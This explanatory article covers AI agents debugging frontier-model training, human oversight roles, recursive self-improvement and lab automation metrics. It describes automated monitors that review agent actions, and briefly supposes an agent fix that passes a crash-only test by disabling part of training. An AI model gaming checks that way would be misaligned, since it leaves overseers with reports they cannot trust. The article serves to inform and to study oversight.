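# Why AI systems that help debug their own training still need human oversight

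## How a frontier model is built, and where people and AI agents take part

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and they now use their existing models to help build the next ones. They do this mostly through AI agents, which are language models that run code and use tools over many steps to complete a task. Agents monitor the long computations that produce a new model, look for faults, write fixes and sort through results. People still choose what to build, check some of the agents' work, and decide whether to release the finished model to the public.

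### From raw data to a released model

Harvard's Belfer Center defines a large language model as a deep learning model that generates and interprets text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). To make one, engineers first collect web pages, books and code, then discard much of this text because it is duplicated, spam or garbled. *Understanding AI*, an online primer, calls this much more complex than simply scraping websites, and a model trained on poor data makes poor predictions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using language models on a massive scale to filter training data, work that used to need human judgement. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities.

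Pre-training comes next. The model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set at random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. For a single token it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. Engineers choose how big the adjustments are (the learning rate), and a bad choice can ruin the result. A training run repeats this loop on many chips, often for weeks or months.

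Engineers follow a training run largely through its loss curve, a plot of the average loss against the number of steps. On a healthy run, the curve drops steeply and then settles into a long, slow decline. A sudden jump or an early plateau suggests that something has gone wrong, but something can also be wrong when the curve is smooth. Engineers also rely on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, usually stored with whatever else the program needs to resume. If chips fail or the loss jumps, the team goes back to the last good checkpoint instead of starting over. The team can also test a checkpoint as if it were a finished model.

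A model fresh from pre-training continues text rather than doing what someone asks. Instruction tuning partly fixes this by training the model on many examples of tasks with correct responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. The program or model that gives the score is called the grader. For a coding task, the grader might run a set of tests and give 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. For an essay, it might be another language model with a marking scheme. The task, its files and tools, and the grader together form an environment. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made himself. A model can therefore help create the tasks used to train its successor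 and grade the successor's attempts. Errors in a grader pass almost directly into the new model, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

Grading and evaluation both produce scores, but training uses a grader's score to change the model's weights, while an evaluation only measures what the model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one evaluation, CORE-Bench, in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to repeat the analysis to see whether the same results come out. Other evaluations test for dangerous abilities or bad conduct. Teams run evaluations on checkpoints during training and again on the finished model, and managers use the results when they decide on release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers frequently start using a new model for their own research before the company releases it, so a model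 can be helping with its successor before outsiders have seen it.

In practice, teams move back and forth between these stages, and some of the work belongs to no single stage. Outsiders also know less about the process than they once did. According to Arize, a software company, the big laboratories regularly published their methods until around GPT-4. Arize treats Microsoft's 109-page technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as an exception to the silence since then.

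### The six phases of research work

Because the stages of training overlap so much, the research institute Epoch AI divided the work by task instead. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which is far too coarse for this purpose. The first task it lists for a computer research scientist, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch considered sorting its own list by training stage but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

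The list follows the research cycle instead. Its six categories, as Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names them, are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a team wonders whether more mathematics in the training data would make its next model better at reasoning. The project might go like this:

| Phase | A task in this project |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose this question over the others competing for the same chips |
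| Design | Plan two small training runs that differ only in their share of mathematics |
| Build | Write the code and put together the two datasets |
| Run | Start both runs, watch them, and restart whichever one crashes |
| Analyse | Work out whether the difference in scores is real or just noise |
| Communicate | Write a memo on the result for the people planning the next model |

Debugging falls mainly under "run", where Epoch has a subcategory for monitoring runs. This covers watching training, RL and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the run back to a healthy state. Debugging also involves the neighbouring phases. The fault that stops a run may be in code that someone wrote a week earlier (build), and some faults are found only when a person notices an odd result (analyse).

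Debugging also takes a lot of time, or did when people had to do it by hand. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers, and all of them described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, including those who had moved into planning and management. Coming up with ideas seemed quick by comparison. One researcher estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. Another said that code is much harder to debug when it gives wrong results without throwing an error. Eight people are a small sample, and they were describing their work before agents could do much of it, but the interviews help explain why companies were so keen to hand debugging over to agents.

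Around 2023, people at Anthropic asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. By 2025 coding agents were writing and editing whole files, and by 2026 they were also running the code and passing hours of work on to other agents. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take about twelve hours. METR counts a length of task as within reach when the model succeeds half the time, so the work still needs checking. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Within about two hours, Claude had found the debugging flag responsible by testing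 one setting at a time, and had confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

The change has been uneven across phases. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by Epoch's categories. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

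### Approving, watching and setting the direction

"Human oversight" can mean quite different things. Imagine an agent looking after a training run overnight when the loss suddenly jumps.

In the strictest arrangement, called having a human in the loop, a person approves each step. The agent proposes a remedy, such as going back to a checkpoint from two hours earlier and lowering the learning rate, and waits until an engineer agrees. An everyday version is the rule that a colleague must read every code change before it joins the shared codebase. Waiting for approval causes delay, and expensive chips may sit idle while the engineer sleeps. Engineers also become more tempted to approve requests without reading them as the number of requests grows.

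Alternatively, the agent makes the repair at once while a person watches and can stop it, an arrangement called "human on the loop". This is faster, but it only works if the person notices trouble in time, and nobody can watch everything when there are many agents. Companies therefore use software to check the agents' work first. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person.

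A person may also do neither and only set the direction, deciding what the agent should aim for, what counts as success, and whether the result deserves more computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that the company's staff still choose priorities, judge which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide when a system is scaled up, paused or released. This role can be quite limited. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, humans chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and agents designed every experiment. Someone in that position controls the goal but may know very little about how the agents reached it.

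One engineer can hold all of these roles in a single afternoon by approving a code change, monitoring a run and choosing the next day's experiment. So when a company says it keeps "humans involved", readers learn little unless they also know which role the humans have, and over which part of the work.

### Recursive self-improvement, partial and full

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Toner and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

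Current definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ in how much human help they allow. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary describes RSI as an AI system improving itself with little to no help from humans. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it does not have such a system. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), defines RSI much more loosely, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The report treats "full RSI" as something further, and OpenAI says its reporting should not be taken as an intention to pursue it. RSI is therefore already happening by OpenAI's definition but has not started by Anthropic's.

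RSI is partial when AI helps build its successor but people still supply something the process needs, whether ideas, checks or decisions, and full when people supply nothing. Anthropic has given a rough description of full autonomy on a single piece of work, in which the AI system would identify a problem, determine what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Anthropic says none of the work it measured in its own laboratory has reached that level.

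Two recent OpenAI models illustrate partial RSI. The Argentine news site Infobae summarised OpenAI's interviews with its researchers in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and said the models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said that the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and in safety monitoring attributed every idea they named for both models to people. These accounts depend on what researchers remember and how generously they share credit, and the idea that Codex helped to change suggests that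 it will be hard to distinguish helping from inventing.

Observers disagree about whether partial RSI leads to full RSI. Some see today's practice as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, and others think it is about as significant as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The workshop participants with strong views were similarly divided. Some expected rapid progress to very high levels of automation, and others expected a plateau well short of that. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data differently.

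## How an AI agent debugs a training run

An engineer who debugs a training run watches its measurements, notices something odd, guesses at possible causes, tests those guesses and fixes the problem. An AI agent can follow the same steps because almost everything it needs is text: logs, code, settings files and columns of numbers. In the earlier example of an agent looking after a training run overnight, suppose the loss jumps during pre-training.

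### From an odd reading to a tested repair

Before the agent starts, an engineer has to give it instructions and access to the run's measurements, code, settings and record of recent changes, and usually some chips on which to run tests. The Decoder reported that when an OpenAI researcher had the model GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, the prompt covered the training settings, the choice of chips, the launch scripts and how to verify the run. Someone must also decide what the agent may do without asking, such as stopping a run that costs a lot per hour.

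The agent then monitors the numbers that the training program reports as it runs, including the loss, the size of the gradient (how sharply the loss on the latest batch of text changes as the weights change) and the number of tokens processed per second. It reads these along with any error messages and returns a short status report. A person has to tell it which earlier run to compare against, because a loss of 2.1 can't be judged good or bad on its own. Agents are already fairly good at monitoring. OpenAI estimated in November that they succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, against 35% for launching them.

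People outside the big laboratories also give this work to agents. In September 2026 Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, described GPT-6 Astra monitoring its own runs, fixing the problems it found and starting again, often with 20 to 50 agents working under one main agent. It put the cost at $100 over two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a junior engineer. A project on that budget is much smaller than a frontier training run, where a bad decision can waste far more money than the agent costs.

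The agent has to tell a real jump in the loss from ordinary noise. Suppose the loss has hovered around 2.10 with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 0.01. A reading of 2.60 is 50 standard deviations above average, far too many to be chance. A reading of 2.12 is only two above, and if the noise follows a bell curve, a run of 100,000 steps would produce more than 2,000 readings at least that high by chance. An ordinary program can raise this sort of alarm, but the agent can add context, such as that one machine reported memory errors eleven minutes before the jump. Engineers choose how large a deviation sets off the alarm, and raising that threshold reduces false alarms but lets more slow damage go unnoticed.

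Next, the agent lists possible causes. It gets the logs, the code and the recent changes, and should return a few hypotheses that make different predictions. It can then test them by starting several short copies of the run from a checkpoint saved just before the jump. One copy stays exactly as it was, to see whether the jump happens again. In each of the others, the agent changes a single thing:

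| Suspected cause | The change | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged batch of text | Skip that batch | No jump, and the batch turns out to contain garbage |
| A faulty chip | Use other machines | No jump, with the same text and settings |
| Too high a learning rate | Lower it | No jump here, and fewer jumps later on other text |
| A recent code change | Go back to the old code | No jump until the new code returns |

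If the agent switched machines and lowered the learning rate at the same time, and the jump went away, nobody would know which change had worked. Even if the agent changed only the learning rate, the result could mislead, because a lower rate makes every adjustment smaller and so can reduce the effect of a damaged batch. The run would then recover with the damaged data still in the dataset.

People can help with knowledge that isn't in any log, such as that a technician replaced some cables that evening. But they also make mistakes. Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher's next step took the session off course.

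Changing one setting at a time can be slow, since an agent with 64 possible causes to check may need 64 tests. If exactly one setting causes the fault, and the job still works with half its settings changed, the agent can change half of them, check whether the fault remains, and keep halving the list of possible causes. This takes six tests because 2⁶ = 64. Separate tests are easier to interpret, though, and an agent with enough chips can run many of them at once.

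Once the agent suspects a cause, it tries to reproduce the fault by putting that cause back. If the jump returns every time the agent restores the old setting and goes away every time the agent removes it, that is strong evidence that the setting is the cause. Intermittent faults are much harder to confirm. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row with the fault still present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one half, five clean runs in a row happen by luck only about 3% of the time. When *p* is one in twenty, it takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Doing 59 runs on thousands of chips would cost too much, so the agent has to find a smaller job that fails in the same way, or an engineer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

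The agent now proposes a fix, which might be a few lines of code, a new setting, or a recommendation to go back to the checkpoint and skip a stretch of text. It should include its evidence so that an engineer can check the reasoning and, where the company requires it, approve the fix. The engineer may also have to choose between a quick remedy and repairing the underlying cause. Skipping the damaged batch gets the run going again, but if a broken program damaged that batch, the program will damage others.

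Finally, the agent runs the job with the fix and checks that the fault is gone and that nothing else has become worse. The first check is usually easy to automate, but the second depends on somebody having thought about what else to measure. For example, a fix that stops crashes by turning off part of the training would pass a test that only checks for crashes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which summarises OpenAI's November findings, reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

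### Anthropic's crash and its 800 small repairs

The clearest published example of this procedure is the crash at Anthropic, in which Claude traced tens of thousands of failing training jobs to one debugging flag. When Claude became involved, people knew something was wrong and roughly when it had started, but the engineer who handed over the incident did not give Claude a list of possible causes or a method.

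The possible causes of the crash were environment settings, which are values that a program reads from the computer it runs on. A large training job can have a great many of them. Claude isolated one, a debugging flag. Such a flag typically makes a program print extra information or run extra checks to help engineers find faults, so few people would suspect it of causing a crash. Claude also reproduced the crash reliably, which made the diagnosis much more certain. Anthropic does not say whether the fix turned the flag off or repaired the fault that the flag triggered. If it only turned the flag off, an engineer who later turned it on again could bring back the crash.

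Claude needed about two hours for work that Anthropic estimates would otherwise have taken two to three days (16 to 24 working hours), so it was perhaps 8 to 12 times faster. This probably saved more than the engineer's time, because training jobs that keep crashing delay everyone waiting for them. But no engineer worked on the same crash without Claude for comparison. Anthropic also chose the case to illustrate its most open-ended class of task, and by its own count Claude fell short in about a quarter of those sessions in May 2026. Anthropic has not described an unsuccessful investigation of a similar crash, which would be just as informative.

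In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. An API lets one program send requests to another. The work was probably more about running software reliably than training a model, but it required many of the same skills.

The engineer who oversaw the fixes estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is around 1,000 working days, or a little over a day per fix, which seems believable for someone working through unfamiliar code. Anthropic's explanation is that fixing other people's bugs is slow, and that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Anthropic also lists these fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company gained repairs it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving four years of an engineer's time. Those repairs are useful because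 small faults accumulate when nobody has time for them, and they make the next serious fault harder to find.

### What GPT-5.3-Codex did for its own training

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), early versions of the model debugged its training, managed its deployment and diagnosed the results of tests and evaluations.

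A model can help debug its own training because developers produce many versions under the same name before the one they release, and earlier versions can help train later ones. Suppose version A already works as a coding agent while version B is still in training. Engineers give A the logs from B's training run, A finds a fault, and the engineers correct it, so B turns out better than it would have otherwise. B can then help with version C. No version rewrites its own weights in this arrangement. OpenAI describes the same arrangement in more general terms, saying that its team used earlier versions to improve the training of later ones and to support their deployment. It doesn't say how many rounds of this there were.

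The research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release. Codex also tracked patterns over the course of training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions in depth and proposed fixes. It built applications that researchers used to see precisely how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. OpenAI Academy's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes a similar example from a month earlier, in which Codex turned the researcher Aidan McLaughlin's hypotheses about training data into interactive charts that he could explore.

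Some of the faults that Codex found were outside training. The engineering team was adapting the harness, the software that passes files to a model and carries out its commands. When users ran into strange behaviour in unusual cases, team members used Codex to find bugs in context rendering, the step that assembles instructions, files and earlier messages into the text that the model receives. A bug in this step can make a good model look bad, because the text it receives may be garbled. Codex also traced the cause of low cache hit rates. A cache stores the results of computations for reuse, so a low hit rate means that the system keeps repeating work, which makes answers slower and more expensive. During the launch, Codex helped to add and remove chips as traffic rose and fell.

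Codex also helped the team interpret early tests with users. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn. The model devised several simple classifiers that searched the text of the session logs for signs of clarifying questions, satisfied or dissatisfied replies, and progress on the task. It ran them over all the logs and reported that users were happier and that the new model made more progress with fewer questions. The model was therefore helping to measure its own improvement, and it relied on text patterns, which are a crude measure of satisfaction. Other test results were unusual or counter-intuitive, so a data scientist worked with the model to build new ways of processing and displaying them. Codex then summarised the key findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

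OpenAI doesn't report how many faults Codex found in the training run, how much time it saved, or how often engineers rejected its fixes. Most of the examples mention only "Codex", a product that had also run on earlier models, so it isn't always clear which model did the work. In nearly every example, a person or team noticed a problem or had a question and then used Codex to deal with it. The journalist Landymore concluded in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims* that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which was perhaps impressive but didn't mean that machines could now rewrite themselves.

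OpenAI's own tests support a modest reading. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, reports that OpenAI ruled out the model having reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, defined as the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer. One of the tests behind this judgement measures debugging on 20 real problems, including odd training measurements, unexpected drops in performance and subtle bugs. Each problem delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the old code, logs and experiment data, and has one attempt to diagnose and explain the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

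A model could help a lot with its own training and still do no better than its predecessor on this test. One reason may be that the test contains only problems that took a team more than a day to solve, while a real training run also produces plenty of easier ones. The model also has much less opportunity to experiment when it works from the records of an old run. In the Anthropic crash, Claude could change a setting on a running system and see what happened. So the low score does not refute the announcement, but it does suggest that Codex helped more by being quick and always available than by solving faults that defeated OpenAI's engineers. On that reading, the word "instrumental" is defensible, but "creating itself" is an overstatement.

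OpenAI has reached the same formal judgement about later models. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family below the High level for self-improvement, including the one that had post-trained Luna.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Researchers at OpenAI used to ask other people for help with broken experiments. Several teams held office hours for troubleshooting, and researchers could post technical questions in an internal channel. In September, OpenAI reported that attendance at office hours had declined during 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. New daily posts in one of the main help channels have also fallen, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel where people answer them. Over roughly the same period, agents did a growing amount of work on technical help and monitoring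 runs.

The drop in questions to colleagues is useful evidence because it reflects what researchers did, not anyone's estimate of the time saved. People with a broken experiment want it to work, so they would presumably go back to asking colleagues if the agents kept giving them useless answers. But other things changed as well, and better tools or clearer documentation could also reduce the number of questions. OpenAI calls its evidence on troubleshooting anecdotal.

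Fewer questions to colleagues don't prove that the agents' answers are right. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's November figures, reports that agents answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time. A researcher may notice a wrong answer at once if the experiment still won't run. If it runs but does something slightly different from what the researcher intended, the mistake could last much longer, and no colleague will have seen the question.

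A help channel also helps people spot shared faults. If five researchers report the same strange error in one morning, whoever reads the channel can guess that the errors have a common cause. If each researcher asks an agent in private instead, all five agents may work around the fault and nobody repairs it. Agents could log what they find in a shared place, but someone at the company would have to set that up. Asking an agent can also mean less contact between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said that small favours, such as help with a script, used to make colleagues more aware of each other, and that each question that goes to Claude is a lost chance for people to work together.

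### Why these faults suited an agent

Each of the successes at Anthropic began with a visible symptom, either crashed jobs or requests that returned errors. The low cache hit rate at OpenAI was also visible to anyone who checked that number. In the crash case, Claude could reproduce the fault, so it could test a suspicion in minutes or hours instead of waiting for the next failure. The fix was also easy to test by checking whether the jobs ran. Similarly, a count of API errors would show whether a batch of fixes had helped, without anyone having to judge the code.

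When all this is in place, an agent can make many bad guesses and still succeed, because each failed test rules something out. It can rely on persistence where a person might need experience. An engineer could also hand over the crash with so little explanation because Claude could get most of the information it needed from the behaviour of the jobs.

The procedure becomes weaker when one of these conditions is missing. A chip that makes an error once a week gives the agent an obvious symptom but very little to test. No single number can show whether a change improved "interaction quality", which Codex analysed for OpenAI, so researchers needed applications that let them look at the model's behaviour themselves. If a fault produces no symptom, the loss curve stays smooth and neither the agent nor the engineer has a reason to start looking.

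## How much of the work agents finish without a person

Agents are well suited to handling crashed jobs and failed requests, but much of model-building is less clear-cut, so the share of work they finish alone depends on which work is counted. Laboratories also have no common way of measuring that share. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting by frontier laboratories on how much of their research AI carries out. Most of the evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about themselves between June and November 2026.

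### OpenAI's success and intervention rates

OpenAI published its first set of figures on 6 September. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It counted only tasks with some evidence of how the work turned out (a ground truth), and excluded those where the classifier was uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

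Success rates generally rose over those months. But over the most recent six months, a person corrected the agent, redirected it or took over at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on steering, so an agent could meet it and still often need help on tasks lasting less than a day.

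In November, OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate when working on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The September and November figures don't form a single series because OpenAI had updated its method by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

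If agents succeed at a fraction *S* of tasks, and people intervene in a fraction *I* of those successes, then agents succeed without help at a rate of *S* × (1 − *I*). Suppose agents succeed at half of all long tasks and people intervene in 60% of the successes. The rate without help is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so a company could accurately report either 50% or 20% for the same work. If people then intervened in only 30% of the successes, the rate without help would rise to 35%, even though agents would be completing no more tasks than before.

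OpenAI also broke its estimates down by type of work, for the period from 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* give some of the less widely reported rates:

| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
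| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers. It has to be fast as well as correct and work with a lot of other software, which may be why agents so often need help with it. Agents generally did better at producing reports or answers than at building systems that other people would rely on. The low rate for environments is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate the whole process, because environments contain the graders that shape the next model.

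An agent is also less likely to finish a job without help when the job involves several types of work, because it has to succeed at each one. In the example of the overnight training run, the agent has to notice the jump in the loss and then restart the run. If it did the first at the 79% rate for monitoring and the second at the 35% rate for launching, and the two were independent, it would manage both without help about 28% of the time (0.79 × 0.35). Restarting from a checkpoint is probably easier than launching a new run, so the real figure may well be higher, though still below 79%.

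The 79% success rate for monitoring also doesn't measure the share of faults that agents catch. On most nights, a healthy training run needs only a correct report that it is healthy. If 80% of monitoring tasks were like that, an agent that always reported a healthy run would succeed at 80% of them and catch no faults. OpenAI's agents certainly do better than that, but readers can't tell much about detection from the success rate unless they also know how many runs had a fault. Even that count would include only the faults that somebody eventually found.

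### The automation levels and Anthropic's index

Anthropic instead measures how large a part AI plays in each piece of work, using a scale from Epoch AI with six automation levels, AL0 to AL5. Mint describes the most important levels, and the overnight training run can illustrate them.

At AL0, the engineer reads the loss curve and repairs the run without AI. At AL1 and AL2, AI gives limited help. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of the task under close human direction. The engineer might ask an agent to compare two checkpoints, read the result, and tell it what to test next. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The engineer might say only that the loss has jumped and ask the agent to find the cause and repair the run. AL5 is full autonomy, with no person in the loop.

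Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, applies this scale to the company's own work. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to build what it calls a prototype R&D Automation Index. The share of its AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That month, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct AI closely. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, though the August figure was apparently still the latest in late November.

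The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look sudden partly because of the scale. If Claude could already do a bit less than "most" of many tasks in February, a moderate improvement would have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. A large improvement within AL3, by contrast, wouldn't show up in the index. The 26% also depends on how Anthropic divides its research into pieces and weights them, so it may not equal 26% of the hours, the computing power or the progress.

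Slack messages and documents are a reasonable source of evidence about who did what, since people wrote most of them for their colleagues and not for a survey. But they are incomplete. An engineer may post that a run is working again without mentioning that she rejected Claude's first three suggestions, or even that Claude was involved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two other weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

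Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that Anthropic's charts show research getting closer to full autonomy. AL4 work has clearly grown, but it could reach 100% with AL5 still at zero, because moving from AL4 to AL5 means removing the human supervisor. That is partly a management decision. A company that required an engineer to approve every repair would have no repairs at AL5 however good its agents were, while a careless company could reach AL5 with agents that weren't ready.

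Outsiders can check the index only in limited ways. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements such as this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how that might work. METR had a high level of access and could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Readers still have to take more on trust than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

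### AI-written code and successful sessions

The most widely quoted figure is probably the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts the figure higher. The two figures may count different things, such as the code Claude writes and the code engineers accept.

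Google has reported a similar rise. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% when the article was published. Human developers still review all of it.

AI can write most of a team's code while people still write as much as before. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and its agents start adding another 400, AI writes 80% of the code, but people still write 100 lines a day. The extra code might be valuable, or it might be experiments that nobody would have written by hand. It also has to go through review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

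Knowing who wrote the code is also of little use in judging who was in charge. Claude has written the code whether an engineer tells it exactly which function to change and how, or gives it a vague goal and comes back two hours later to a finished program. This helps explain why Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only 26% of its research and development in August. Most of the research work was still at AL3, where Claude may produce nearly all of the text while a person decides what comes next.

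Anthropic's success rate for open-ended sessions, such as the investigation of the mass crash, is closer to a measure of ability. By Anthropic's count, the rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Such a large rise suggests a real improvement, even if Anthropic judged success generously, provided that it was equally generous both times.

This 76% and OpenAI's 35% for tasks of four to eight hours don't show that Claude is twice as good as OpenAI's agents, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that agents finished without help, while Anthropic's covers all successful sessions, including those to which a researcher may have contributed a lot. In the open-ended sessions that Anthropic examined for wrong turns, researchers were still choosing next steps, sometimes badly. The two figures also come from different tasks, months and models.

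### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

Even two measurements in hours may not be comparable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the laboratories' internal results with METR's measurements of task length, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. By his calculation, agents reached 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google had published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. In early 2026, METR measured about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate. Naam extrapolated to newer models and got task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

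Part of this gap comes from comparing agents with different groups of people. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, a gap of about three times would remain at OpenAI and four times at Google. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, since test designers tend to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

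His choice of 80% also strongly affects the result. Real requests are sometimes ambiguous or impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and an agent with a few ordinary failures would fall below 80% on tasks of almost any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and he says that other reasonable adjustments would leave his main conclusions intact. But the 16-minute figure still depends heavily on these choices. OpenAI's own estimate of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours sounds far more impressive, although it describes much the same agents. A researcher who can easily check the result and try again may accept 46%, but someone who wants to leave an agent alone with an expensive training run needs a rate much higher than 80%.

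Relying on AI judges is another problem. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic used AI to help rate its own work. AI judges can cover thousands of sessions, but they may miss the same mistakes as the agents they judge. They can also misjudge how long a task would have taken a person. Agents succeed more often at short tasks, so if a judge mistakenly puts a one-hour task in the two-to-four-hour band, that band's success rate will tend to rise.

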